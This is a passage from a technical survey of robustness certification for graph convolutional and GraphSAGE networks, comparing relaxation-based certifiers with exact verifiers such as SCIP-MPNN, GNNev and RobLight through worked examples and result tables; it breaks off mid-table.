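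For a network with one hidden layer, this slope is almost the only difference between the two methods, provided that the calculation subtracts the rival class's last-layer weights from those of the predicted class before combining the inequalities. Both methods then replace every undetermined unit with the top edge of the triangle or a line through the origin, and pick the worst flips for the resulting linear function. The 2019 dual also allows the least-area slopes, so optimising the slopes there, as Zügner and Günnemann did in one comparison, can give a bound at least as good as either fixed rule.

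### From the inequalities to a verdict

After the last layer, the method has a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead over a given rival. Each flip lowers this bound by a fixed amount. The method greedily picks the most damaging flips within both budgets, using the same sorting step as the 2019 dual. If, for every rival class, the bound is still positive after the worst flips, the node has a certificate.

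If not, the method tests the same flips on the real network, as in 2019, which also gives an upper bound on the robust share.

In the two-node example, the top edges give

$$h_1 \le x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2, \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac12 x_1 + x_2,$$

so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most $1.5\,(x_1 + x_2)$. With one flip, the margin $c - h_1 - h_2$ is at least $c - 1.5$, the same value that the 2019 relaxation gives.

The polyhedra method also tends to rank flips incorrectly, as the dual does. In the three-feature version of the example, both methods test the first feature and miss the counterexample.

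### Keeping a shared term from counting twice

In the example by Chen and colleagues with the scores $a + b$ and $b$, separate intervals allowed a lead of −0.5, but linear functions give a tighter bound. Suppose the ranges of $a$ and $b$ come from $a = 1 - x/2$ and $b = 2 - y$, where $x$ and $y$ are binary features that both start at 0. The linear functions for the two scores are then $3 - x/2 - y$ and $2 - y$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $y$ and leaves $1 - x/2$, which is at least 0.5, so the prediction has a certificate.

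The example somewhat overstates the new method's advantage over intervals, because intervals also reach 0.5 with the formula of Liu and colleagues, which subtracts the last-layer weights first.

The looseness of interval bounds is harder to remove when one flip changes two different units. Let $a = 3 - x$ be the score of the predicted class and $b = 2 - x$ the score of the rival, with the same feature $x$ in both. The lead is 1 whatever the attacker does. Interval bounds put $a$ between 2 and 3 and $b$ between 1 and 2, which allows a lead of zero, so they give no certificate. The last layer has no common unit to cancel, because the two scores share only the input feature. Bounds that are linear functions of the input keep the dependence on $x$, so it cancels when the scores are subtracted.

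### Deeper networks

Expressing bounds in terms of the original features should matter more as a network gets deeper. Zügner and Günnemann compute activation bounds with the interval rule from the second hidden layer on, and they left adapting more accurate bounds to later work. The polyhedra method computes the range of every unit, at any depth, from functions of the original features and under the original budgets.

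Add a second hidden layer to the two-node example, with a single unit

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.6).$$

Suppose the rival class has score $g$ and the predicted class has a constant score of 0.2. One flip never lifts $h_1 + h_2$ above 1, so $g$ is always zero and the prediction is robust. The interval rule lets both hidden values reach 1 together, which puts the input of the new unit between −1.6 and 0.4. The unit is then undetermined, the triangle relaxation allows $g$ to reach 0.3, and the 2019 method finds a lowest lead of −0.1. The polyhedra method uses the bound $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.5$, so the input is at most −0.1, the unit is always off, and the method certifies the node.

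In a network with one hidden layer, like those in the 2019 experiments, this advantage doesn't arise.

### The uncertainty region

Two methods may rank differently at different budgets, so a comparison at one budget can mislead. Chen and colleagues add up the gap over a range of budgets and call the result the uncertainty region. Writing $U(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ for the upper and lower bounds at global budget $Q$, as fractions of all nodes, and summing over the 50 budgets of their comparison, one gets

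$$\text{uncertainty region} = \sum_{Q} \bigl( U(Q) - L(Q) \bigr).$$

On a plot of both bounds against the budget, this is the area between the two curves. It also has a reading for single nodes. Take three nodes with these results:

| Node | Certificates up to | Counterexamples from | Undecided budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 flips | 11 flips | 9 and 10 |
| B | 3 flips | 4 flips | none |
| C | 20 flips | 27 flips | 21 to 26 |

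Node A adds one third to the gap at each of two budgets, and node C adds one third at each of six, so the uncertainty region is 8/3, or about 2.7. This is also the average number of budgets at which a node is undecided. Dividing it by the number of budgets in the range gives the average gap.

The measure is useful for comparing methods on the same network, but of little use for comparing the robustness of different networks. The uncertainty region is zero if every prediction can be changed by one known flip, and also if every node has a certificate at every budget. Because the measure is an average, it can be small even when the gap is wide at the few budgets an evaluator cares about. It also doesn't show whether a gap comes from a weak search or a loose proof, since both widen the region equally.

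### A repaired program against a new method

Chen and colleagues used the three citation graphs from the 2019 experiments. They compared their method with the released code for the 2019 dual and with a version in which they had corrected the upper bound calculation. The table gives the uncertainty region, with the average gap over 50 budgets in brackets. The polyhedra figures are for the TopK variant.

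| Graph | Dual, original code | Dual, corrected | Polyhedra (TopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3.32 (6.6%) | 1.81 (3.6%) | 1.79 (3.6%) |
| Cora-ML | 6.24 (12.5%) | 4.51 (9.0%) | 4.42 (8.8%) |
| PubMed | 9.60 (19.2%) | 5.81 (11.6%) | 5.93 (11.9%) |

The polyhedra method narrows the region by 46% on Citeseer, 29% on Cora-ML and 38% on PubMed compared with the original code, but nearly all of that reduction comes from correcting the code. The correction alone narrowed the region by 1.51, 1.73 and 3.79, respectively. Moving from the corrected code to the polyhedra method narrowed it by a further 0.02 on Citeseer and 0.09 on Cora-ML, and widened it by 0.12 on PubMed. The preprint's abstract claims tighter bounds than before, which is true relative to the program people had been using since 2019. Relative to the corrected program, the bounds are only slightly tighter on Citeseer and Cora-ML,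 and are looser on PubMed.

A difference this small is to be expected for networks with one hidden layer, where the mathematics of the two methods differs in little besides a slope.

The repair changed only the upper bound, so the figures also show how much the original code had overstated it. Averaged over the 50 budgets, the error was about 3 percentage points on Citeseer, 3.5 on Cora-ML and 7.6 on PubMed. The error does not affect the 2019 certificates.

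A bug like this in the search for counterexamples is easy to miss because the reported results are still correct. If the bug made the program issue false certificates, someone would eventually find an attack that breaks a "certified" node. But the program checks every counterexample it reports on the real network, and an upper bound that is too high is still an upper bound. The bug only leaves more nodes undecided, which readers will naturally blame on the relaxation. Running any independent attack on the undecided nodes could have exposed the problem.

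The close agreement between the corrected dual and the polyhedra method is weak evidence that the remaining gap is hard to close, because both methods choose their flips from nearly the same linear function and so will tend to miss the same counterexamples. A different kind of search might still settle many of the undecided nodes.

### Lower bounds at ten flips

The certificates can be compared separately. At a global budget of 10 flips, Chen and colleagues report these lower bounds on the robust share:

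| Graph | Intervals | Dual | Polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.14% | 21.38% | 21.56% |
| Cora-ML | 13.72% | 55.03% | 55.16% |
| PubMed | 2.23% | 12.94% | 13.6% |

The largest gain in the lower bound comes from replacing intervals with linear relaxations, which multiplies it by ten on Citeseer, by four on Cora-ML and by about six on PubMed. Keeping the polyhedra method's upper bound but taking certificates only from intervals would widen the gap on Cora-ML by 41 percentage points at this budget.

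The two linear relaxations perform similarly. On Citeseer the polyhedra method gains 0.18 points, or about six of the graph's 3,312 papers, and on Cora-ML it gains about four papers. Its gain on PubMed is more substantial, at 0.66 points, or around 130 of 19,717 papers. Yet PubMed is the graph where the polyhedra method has the wider uncertainty region. Since it certifies more nodes there at ten flips, it must either find fewer counterexamples or certify fewer nodes at other budgets.

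These figures mostly fit those from 2019. Zügner and Günnemann certified 17% of the nodes on Citeseer and 54% on Cora-ML at twelve flips, and the shares here are slightly higher, as expected with a slightly smaller budget. PubMed is the exception, with 15% at twelve flips in 2019 and 12.94% at ten in 2024. For one network under fixed settings, the robust share can't rise as the budget grows. The certified share could rise only if the method didn't count nodes certified at a larger budget as certified at smaller ones. More likely, the trained networks differ. If so, retraining changed the certified share on PubMed by more than two percentage points, several times as much as the choice between dual and polyhedra did.

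The preprint's table of graph sizes appears to swap Citeseer and Cora. The graph with 3,312 papers and 3,703 features is Citeseer, and the one with 2,995 papers and 2,879 features is Cora-ML. The swap seems to affect only the description of the data, because if the results had the same mistake, Cora-ML would have a certified share of about 21% and Citeseer 55%, the reverse of what the 2019 experiments found.

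### Running time

Chen and colleagues report that their method also makes certification faster, so speed may be the better reason to use it where the bounds are nearly equal. The method saves time by calculating forwards, which lets it derive the inequalities for each hidden unit once and reuse them for every target node within reach. The 2019 method instead cuts out a neighbourhood for each target and works backwards through it for each rival class.

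Intervals should still require the least computation of the three, since they use only two numbers per unit. A polyhedral inequality has a coefficient for every feature entry that can influence the unit. For a target with ten papers in its Cora-ML neighbourhood, each inequality for each class score can have up to 28,790 coefficients.

The size of the budget ought to matter less than one might fear. In all three methods it enters where the calculation picks the most damaging flips, and picking the largest entries of a list doesn't require sorting the whole list. The Max variant avoids even that. For the activation bounds of the dual, Zügner and Günnemann give a running time over the whole graph proportional to

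$$h\,(N D + E q),$$

with $h$ hidden units, $N$ nodes, $D$ features per node, $E$ edges and a local budget of $q$. The global budget doesn't appear at all. On Cora-ML, $ND$ is about 8.6 million and $Eq$ about 0.24 million, so doubling the local budget would add only around 3% if the two terms have similar constants. This is an operation count for one stage of the method, and a program that sorts more than it needs to, or recomputes neighbourhoods at each budget, can scale worse.

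Tracing the curves over 50 budgets multiplies the work with any method, but an evaluator can avoid most of it. A certificate at 20 flips also covers all smaller budgets, and a counterexample with 20 flips also works for all larger ones. A binary search can therefore find each bound for a node in about six calculations instead of 50.

### What the method leaves out

The evidence for the polyhedra method comes from three citation graphs with binary word features and fixed edges. The method requires fixed edges because its averaging rule needs known weights, and changing the edges changes those weights.

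Binary features are less of an obstacle in principle, because the inequalities would stay valid for a numerical feature and only the selection step would need a new rule. But they can be an awkward fit for the example Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work, in which an author chooses a publication date to mislead the classifier. If the network has one binary feature for each possible year, moving a paper from 2019 to 2020 takes two flips, and the budget also permits a paper with two publication years or none. Certificates remain valid because they cover both realistic and impossible changes, but a counterexample may describe a paper that can't exist.

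A journal version by Chen and colleagues appeared in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2026. Its abstract contains the same three claims as the preprint's: both bounds are tighter, certification is faster, and using the method during training can further improve the robustness of GCNs. The figures above come from the 2024 preprint.

### Two other relaxations

Other groups were working on relaxations for GCNs at about the same time. In *Graph Convolutional Network Robustness Verification Algorithm Based on Dual Approximation*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stay close to the 2019 approach. They replace the activation functions with convex constraints and use a linear program to bound the worst-case margin under changes to node attributes.

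A larger departure came from Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, who let features and edges vary together. They describe the possible values at each layer by a polynomial zonotope. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points one gets from a centre $c$ by adding fixed vectors $g_i$, each multiplied by a factor $\alpha_i$ that ranges from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of these factors:

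$$\left\{\, c + \sum_i \Bigl( \prod_k \alpha_k^{e_{ki}} \Bigr) g_i \ :\ -1 \le \alpha_k \le 1 \right\},$$

where the exponents $e_{ki}$ are whole numbers. The set can be curved and nonconvex, which no pair of linear inequalities can express.

Uncertain edges create products of uncertain quantities. Suppose an edge has an uncertain weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and after two averaging steps some value contains the term $w(1 - w)$. Interval arithmetic treats $w$ and $1 - w$ as independent, so it allows anything from 0 to 1. If we instead write $w = (1 + \alpha)/2$, with a single factor $\alpha$ between -1 and 1, the term becomes $(1 - \alpha^2)/4$, which can't exceed 0.25. This bound is tighter because the representation preserves the fact that both steps use the same weight.

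This lets the method handle several averaging steps, whereas the whole-graph certificate of 2020 was limited to one. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff describe their method as the first to verify GCNs over several steps when both features and edges are uncertain. It accepts any activation function that acts on each entry separately, and its running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain features and edges. Verifying every possible graph in turn would take more than a million checks with just 20 uncertain edges. In experiments on three datasets, the zonotope method soon became faster than this enumeration as the number of graphs grew, and the sets it computed were tight.

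As with the other relaxations, a failed proof does not settle whether the prediction is robust, because the point in the final set where another class outscores the predicted one may not correspond to any real graph.

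## 2024 to 2026: exact verifiers and the cost of closing the gap

A relaxation leaves an input undecided when its lower bound on the margin is negative but the change that attains this bound does not alter the real network's prediction. An exact verifier then splits the problem into cases with less uncertainty, bounds the margin in each one, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. It stops when every case has a positive bound, which certifies robustness, or when some case yields a counterexample. Because deciding robustness to edge changes is NP-complete, the number of cases can grow exponentially, so a verifier's practical value depends on how many inputs it settles within its time limit.

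### Splitting an undecided input

The two-node example was undecided at $c = 1.2$ because the triangle relaxation allowed a margin of −0.3, although no actual flip brings the margin below 0.2. The triangle is needed only while the sign of a hidden unit's input is unknown, because ReLU is linear on each side of zero.

With $x_1$ and $x_2$ again counting the flips of first and second features, the inputs are $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $z_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$, and the budget requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Splitting on both signs gives four cases:

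| Case | $h_1 + h_2$ | Largest value | Lowest margin at $c = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \ge 0$ | $3(x_1 + x_2) - 2$ | 1 | 0.2 |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1 | 0.2 |
| $z_1 \le 0,\ z_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$ | 1 | 0.2 |
| $z_1 \le 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Every allowed change falls into one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the node is certified robust. Each case is a small linear program, and the bounds hold even if the attacker can make fractional flips.

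A verifier can often skip some of the cases. If the first unit is off, then $h_1 = 0$, and since $h_2$ never exceeds 1, the margin is at least 0.2 whether the second unit is on or off. The verifier therefore needs to split on the second unit only when the first is on, which leaves three cases instead of four.

Splitting also finds counterexamples that a relaxation misses. In the version with a third feature, which adds 2.4 to the first unit's input and nothing to the second's, the earlier methods tested the wrong flip at $c = 1.2$. When the first unit is on and the second is off, the sum of the hidden values is $2x_1 + x_2 + 2.4x_3 - 1$, which reaches its maximum of 1.4 at $x_3 = 1$. Evaluating the real network with this flip confirms a margin of −0.2.

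The number of cases can double with each undetermined ReLU. If all 352 ReLUs around a target with ten direct neighbours were undetermined, there could be about $10^{106}$ cases. A verifier can also split on edges, with the edge present in one case and absent in the other.

### Leaving the search to a general solver

Hojny, Zhang, Campos and Misener built the verifier SCIP-MPNN, which they describe in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*. They write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and hand it to an existing solver. Each hidden unit gets a variable $s$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

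$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - \underline z\,(1 - s), \qquad h \le \overline z\, s.$$

Setting $s = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $s = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver first lets $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $s$ from the last two inequalities gives the upper edge of the 2019 triangle, so the solver starts from the 2019 relaxation and then splits on fractional values of $s$.

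Edges work similarly. Let $A$ be 1 if an edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $x$ be a hidden value that the edge would carry, with activation bounds $\underline x$ and $\overline x$. A new variable $p$ stands for the product $Ax$:

$$\underline x\, A \le p \le \overline x\, A, \qquad x - \overline x\,(1 - A) \le p \le x - \underline x\,(1 - A).$$

These constraints force $p = x$ if $A = 1$ and $p = 0$ if $A = 0$. The variable $p$ can therefore replace the products of edges and hidden values that made the minimisation nonconvex in the 2020 work on edge deletions.

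SCIP-MPNN and the two later tools verify GraphSAGE networks, which differ slightly from the GCN. A GraphSAGE layer multiplies each node's own vector by one weight matrix and an aggregate of its neighbours' vectors by another. The aggregate is a sum in SCIP-MPNN, and the later tools also allow a maximum or a mean. None of the three tools handles the GCN's degree-dependent weights.

They also don't settle the nodes that Zügner and Günnemann or Chen and colleagues left undecided, because those nodes face an attacker who can flip a limited number of features. Hojny and colleagues' formulation can include feature changes, but their experiments cover only edge changes. When the edges are fixed, averaging over neighbours is another linear layer, and Lu and colleagues suggest using an exact verifier for ordinary neural networks, such as Marabou.

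### SCIP-MPNN and the use of the budget

Both sets of inequalities contain activation bounds, and the wider these are, the weaker the solver's starting point. The simplest way to bound a sum over neighbours ignores the budget and lets every fragile edge appear or vanish. Hojny and colleagues instead start from the original neighbours and allow only as many changes as the local budget permits. If $\ell_u$ is the least that node $u$ could contribute to a hidden unit at node $v$, the lower bound on the unit's input is

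$$\sum_{u \in N(v)} \ell_u + b + \min_{|C| \le q_v} \sum_{u \in C} \Delta_u,$$

where $N(v)$ contains the original neighbours, $b$ is the bias, and $C$ is a set of at most $q_v$ changes. Deleting a neighbour changes the total by $\Delta_u = -\ell_u$, and adding one changes it by $\Delta_u = \ell_u$. As in the 2019 method, sorting finds the worst changes.

Suppose five neighbours contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a sum, and the attacker may delete at most two of them. The simple rule gives a lower bound of 0 because it allows all five to be deleted. Under the two-deletion budget, at least three neighbours remain, so the sum is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

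A second version repeats this calculation during the search, once some edges have a fixed state. In an example from the paper, a node has a budget of three changes. The simple rule puts its next value between −9 and 9, and accounting for the budget raises the lower bound to −4. The search then deletes one edge, adds another and leaves two node pairs unchanged. Only one change remains in the budget, so the bounds tighten further.

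Hojny and colleagues added these rules to SCIP, an open-source solver. They report that it solved node classification problems from earlier papers in a fraction of a second, and that the tighter bounds let it solve 266 more graph classification problems. On robust inputs, the rules also cut SCIP's disadvantage against Gurobi, a commercial solver, from a factor of ten to a factor of three. In node classification, the attacker can only delete edges, since a new edge could bring any node of a large graph within reach of the target. In graph classification, where the graphs are smaller, the attacker can also add edges.

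### GNNev and the layers

SCIP-MPNN gives the solver the entire network at once. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026) introduces GNNev, which works more gradually. GNNev first computes activation bounds for all layers, then gives the solver only the last layer, whose inputs may take any values within their bounds. If no other class can outscore the predicted class even under these loose constraints, the prediction is robust and the verifier stops.

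If another class can score higher than the predicted one, the values that allow this may be ones that the earlier layers can never produce together, so they aren't yet a counterexample. GNNev then adds the preceding layer and solves the problem again, reusing what the solver derived in the previous round. The last round includes the whole network, so its answer is exact.

This order suits node classification because the last layer needs outputs for only one node and each earlier layer involves a larger neighbourhood. The verifier may therefore certify a robust node before the problem grows large. For whole-graph classification, every layer covers every node, so the saving is smaller. On Cora with sum aggregation, working layer by layer reduced the average time from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds. With maximum aggregation, solving the full problem at once was faster on slightly more than half of the nodes.

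GNNev also has new rules for bounding a maximum or a mean. In an example from the paper, a node has three neighbours, two of which the attacker can remove. The attacker can also add either of two others, but the budget allows only one change.

| Neighbour | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0 | 1 |
| first removable | 2 | 3 |
| second removable | 3 | 5 |
| first addable | −3 | 4 |
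| second addable | −2 | 2 |

The plain rules ignore the budget, and the tighter ones respect it:

| Aggregate | Plain bounds | Bounds for one change |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

For the maximum, the worst change is to remove the neighbour that is at least 3. The other removable neighbour stays and is at least 2, so the maximum can't fall below 2. For the mean, the worst change is to add the neighbour that could be as low as −3, which gives (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. Adding the same neighbour at its upper bound gives the highest mean, (1 + 3 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.25. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska prove that some allowed change always attains these bounds, provided the neighbours' values can vary independently.

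That condition fails in deeper layers, where the ranges grow quickly. For the Cora network with sum aggregation and a budget of one deletion, the average distance between a unit's lower and upper activation bounds was 0.58 in the first layer, 7.5 in the second and 92 in the third. The plain rules gave 105 in the third layer, so using the budget narrowed the ranges, but they still grew more than tenfold with each layer.

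### GNNev against SCIP-MPNN

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska compared the two tools on three-layer networks with sum aggregation. For each task, a tool had 300 seconds on a single processor core to decide whether one prediction was robust to edge deletions. Both tools used Gurobi, and the comparison uses the faster of two versions of SCIP-MPNN. The times below are averages in seconds.

| Dataset | Tasks | Edge budget | SCIP-MPNN solved | Time | GNNev solved | Time |
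|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2 | 2,708 | 13.9 | 2,708 | 5.1 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 2,706 | 13.9 | 2,708 | 8.1 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 2 | 3,307 | 9.6 | 3,312 | 6.8 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 10 | 3,307 | 10.3 | 3,308 | 9.5 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 167 | 111.6 | 185 | 37.9 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 10 | 70 | 212.5 | 136 | 79.4 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 2 | 491 | 121.5 | 495 | 106.2 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 10 | 20 | 277.5 | 210 | 60.3 |

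At a budget of two, GNNev finished every Cora task within 40 seconds and every CiteSeer task within 120 seconds. This closed the gap for this question on both graphs, and SCIP-MPNN came within five tasks of closing it too. GNNev was usually faster, but at a budget of 50 on CiteSeer it finished ten fewer tasks than SCIP-MPNN.

Whole graphs were much harder to verify. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska report that 6.1% of the solvable ENZYMES tasks at a budget of two were finished by GNNev but not by SCIP-MPNN. Their counts of which tool was faster imply that GNNev finished about 33 tasks on which SCIP-MPNN ran out of time, while SCIP-MPNN finished about 29 on which GNNev did. Running both tools would therefore have settled more graphs than running either alone. GNNev had a clear advantage at larger budgets, where SCIP-MPNN finished almost no tasks.

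The average times must exclude unfinished tasks, so they can make a tool that finishes only the easy tasks look fast. At a budget of ten on ENZYMES, GNNev's 390 timeouts alone would have raised an average over all tasks to at least 195 seconds.

### RobLight and the search over edges

GNNev and SCIP-MPNN rely on general-purpose optimisation solvers. Lu and colleagues suspected that such solvers can't exploit the structure of a graph network, and replaced them in RobLight with a direct search over the edges. At each step, some fragile edges have a fixed state and the rest are open. A fast test then returns one of three results.

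The test first runs the network on the graph with every open edge in its original state. If the prediction changes, that graph is a counterexample. Otherwise, the test computes intervals for every hidden value over all possible states of the open edges. If these intervals guarantee that the predicted class always has the highest score, the branch contains no counterexample. If neither step gives an answer, the test returns "unknown", and RobLight picks an open edge and splits the branch in two. One new branch keeps the edge in its original state, while the other changes it and uses one unit of the budget. Once the budget is used up, only one graph remains in the branch, so the test always gives a definite answer.

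Take the earlier node with a value of 1 and neighbours with values 5, 3 and −7, but let the margin be the average plus 1.5. On the original graph the margin is 2. If the attacker may delete one edge, the first test answers "unknown", because the intervals allow deleting both the 5 and the 3, which would give −1.5. RobLight then splits on the edge to the 5:

- With the edge deleted, no budget remains, and the margin is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.
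- With the edge kept, the lowest possible average is (1 + 5 − 7)/3, or about −0.33, so the margin is at least 1.17.

Both branches are safe, so the prediction is robust to one deletion. If the attacker may delete two edges, the first branch still has a deletion left. Splitting on the edge to the 3 then produces the graph with a margin of −1.5, which is a counterexample.

RobLight speeds up the search in several ways. It stores the hidden values and recomputes only those that an edge change can affect. It splits first on edges close to the target and tries the changed state before the original one, since that branch has less budget left. Where the aggregate is a sum or a mean, it also multiplies by the weights before combining the neighbours, which gives tighter bounds. Suppose an optional neighbour has the vector (1, 1) and the next weights are 1 and −1. Its contribution is 1 − 1 = 0 whether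 or not the edge exists. If the intervals were computed before the multiplication, the neighbour could be present for one entry and absent for the other, so the bounds on its contribution would be −1 and 1.

On the Cora tasks that every version finished, these refinements together cut the average time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds. Using the budget to tighten the bounds, which was central to SCIP-MPNN, made almost no difference here, although it would have settled the example above without a split.

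The search is still exponential. Lu and colleagues measure how its cost grows by an exploration ratio $\alpha$, defined so that the number of tests is

$$2^{\alpha(|F| + 1)},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of fragile edges. A full enumeration has a ratio close to 1, and RobLight averaged about 0.29 on Cora with sum aggregation. At that ratio, 40 fragile edges require about 3,800 tests instead of the roughly $2 \times 10^{12}$ of a full search. At the measured speed of 0.005 milliseconds per test, that takes a fiftieth of a second. With 100 fragile edges the search would need about 650 million tests and close to an hour.

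### Results with four layers

Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on four-layer networks with sum aggregation. The node tasks allowed only deletions, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and a 300-second time limit. The whole-graph tasks also allowed insertions, with six combinations of global and local budgets up to 5 and a 600-second time limit. The table shows task totals across all budgets, with average times for finished tasks in brackets. Wisconsin is a small graph in which neighbouring nodes often have different labels.

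| Dataset | Tasks | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.4 s) | 7,509 (27 s) | 8,912 (54 s) |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.1 s) | 12,193 (15 s) | 12,935 (13 s) |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 992 (1.2 s) | 768 (18 s) | 844 (39 s) |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 (0.1 s) | not tested | 478 (129 s) |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 (16 s) | not tested | 672 (114 s) |

RobLight finished 99.8% of the tasks on both citation graphs. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that it outperforms GNNev, and Chia-Hsuan Lu belongs to both teams. The extra layer also reversed the order of the older tools. SCIP-MPNN finished more node tasks than GNNev, even though it used the open-source solver.

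The MUTAG result is a limited test of RobLight's ability to prove robustness, because only 58 of the 1,128 tasks were robust. In the others, RobLight only had to find a counterexample, which is what it does fastest. On ENZYMES, it averaged 38 seconds on the 559 robust tasks it finished, more than twice its overall average. The solver-based tools, by contrast, handle robust inputs more easily than non-robust ones.

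RobLight can also compute a node's largest safe budget exactly, which Lu and colleagues believe no earlier tool could do. On Cora with sum aggregation, one deletion was enough to change the class of 580 of the 2,708 nodes, and two were enough for another 349. No set of deletions could change the class of 1,447 nodes. Cora has only two incoming edges per paper on average, so many of these nodes may have had few edges to delete. Seventeen nodes remained undecided after 600 seconds.

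Lu and colleagues describe exact verification as still extremely limited in scale. They know of no published exact analysis of a graph network with more than four layers of width 32.

### What a timeout does to the bounds

An exact verifier that runs out of time leaves the input undecided, as a relaxation does. The counts from the four-layer Cora network with sum aggregation show how much this matters. For these counts, the predicted class must beat every other class.

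| Deletions allowed | Robust share according to GNNev | Robust share according to RobLight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% to 78.8% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 40.7% to 69.8% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 35.5% to 64.9% | 54.3% |
| 10 | 35.6% to 61.7% | 53.6% to 53.8% |

Both tools are exact given enough time, but GNNev's gap reached 29 percentage points. GNNev certified 964 nodes at ten deletions but only 962 at five, so it must have run out of time at five deletions on at least two of the nodes it certified at ten.

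GNNev's results for three-layer networks on ENZYMES show where the gap is widest:

| Deletions allowed | Certificates | Counterexamples | Undecided | Range for the robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 18 | 0 | 97% |
| 2 | 399 | 96 | 105 | 66.5% to 84% |
| 5 | 43 | 109 | 448 | 7.2% to 81.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 201 | 390 | 1.5% to 66.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 542 | 56 | 0.3% to 9.7% |

With one deletion, the solver has few modified graphs to check, and with 50 it can find a counterexample for almost every input graph. In between, counterexamples are rarer and proofs are long. At five deletions, the bounds establish little more than that some input graphs are robust and others are not.

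For the smallest budgets, simple enumeration may work better than a sophisticated verifier. An average ENZYMES graph has about 124 edges, so trying every set of one or two deletions takes fewer than 8,000 runs of a small network. At a few milliseconds per run, this takes well under a minute, whereas GNNev left 105 graphs undecided after 300 seconds each. At five deletions there are more than 200 million sets, too many to enumerate in practice.

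### Which changes and which rivals

A verdict of "robust" also depends on the fragile edges that the evaluator chose. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska call GNNev a "conditional exact verifier" for this reason. When they tested insertions on the node datasets, they randomly picked one possible new incoming edge for each node. A Cora paper has about 2,700 possible new incoming edges, so a certificate from that experiment covers only a tiny fraction of the edges an attacker might add. GNNev finished all the insertion tasks on Cora largely because there were so few edges to consider.

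If the evaluator later allows more edges, a counterexample remains valid because the attacker can still make the same change, but a certificate may no longer hold. Results from a small set of fragile edges therefore give an upper bound on the robust share for a larger set, but no lower bound.

The number of rival classes creates the same asymmetry. SCIP-MPNN checks only whether the predicted class beats the next class in the list. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska used this easier check for their comparison, so the times of 40 and 120 seconds and the figure of 6.1% all refer to it. On MUTAG, which has only two classes, the check covers every rival. Cora has seven classes, so a node that is safe from one rival may still lose to any of the other five.

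On the four-layer Cora network with one deletion, RobLight certified 92.8% of the nodes against one chosen rival class, but only 78.5% against all rival classes. With ten deletions, the shares were 78.4% and 53.6%. To get a full certificate from SCIP-MPNN, an evaluator would have to repeat the check for every rival class.

GNNev lets the evaluator set a range for each feature of each node, but it does not limit how many features may change at once. For binary features, a range from 0 to 1 at every entry would let the attacker change every feature of every paper. A certificate for that range would cover any number of flips, but it would be far harder to obtain than one for twelve flips.

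### When exact verifiers disagree

Published counts suggest that two exact verifiers, SCIP-MPNN and RobLight, gave opposite verdicts on some nodes, which should never happen. For the four-layer Cora network with one deletion and one rival, Lu and colleagues report that SCIP-MPNN found 2,541 robust nodes. RobLight settled all 2,708 nodes and found 2,514 robust. SCIP-MPNN must therefore have certified at least 27 nodes for which RobLight found a counterexample.

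RobLight and GNNev each found 194 non-robust nodes, although GNNev left 480 undecided. SCIP-MPNN found 158 and left only nine undecided. On CiteSeer, RobLight and GNNev each found 205, and SCIP-MPNN found 179. This suggests that SCIP-MPNN is the source of the disagreement, which Lu and colleagues don't explain. The cause could be a programming error, a numerical tolerance in the solver, or a difference in how the experiment specified the problem for each tool. Ties can't explain it, because RobLight counts them as robust and SCIP-MPNN does not.

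Lu and colleagues report a separate fault in the version of SCIP-MPNN that uses Gurobi, which can wrongly classify a problem as having no solution, and they avoided that version. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska used the Gurobi version in their three-layer comparison, but the two tools found the same number of robust Cora nodes at budgets of 1, 2 and 5.

Running the network on the altered graphs would settle the disputed cases, but a false certificate is harder to detect when nobody has a counterexample. Mixed-integer solvers can in principle produce a proof that a separate program can check, and Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska point out that RobLight does not produce one. It is much faster, but its users have to trust it whenever it reports that a prediction is robust.

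## What a pair of bounds lets an evaluator conclude

Suppose a laboratory has trained a GraphSAGE network to label molecules as harmful or harmless, and wants to know how robust it is when an attacker can change up to two edges. An evaluator runs a certifier and an attack on 200 test graphs and gets these (invented) results:

| Verdict | Graphs | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
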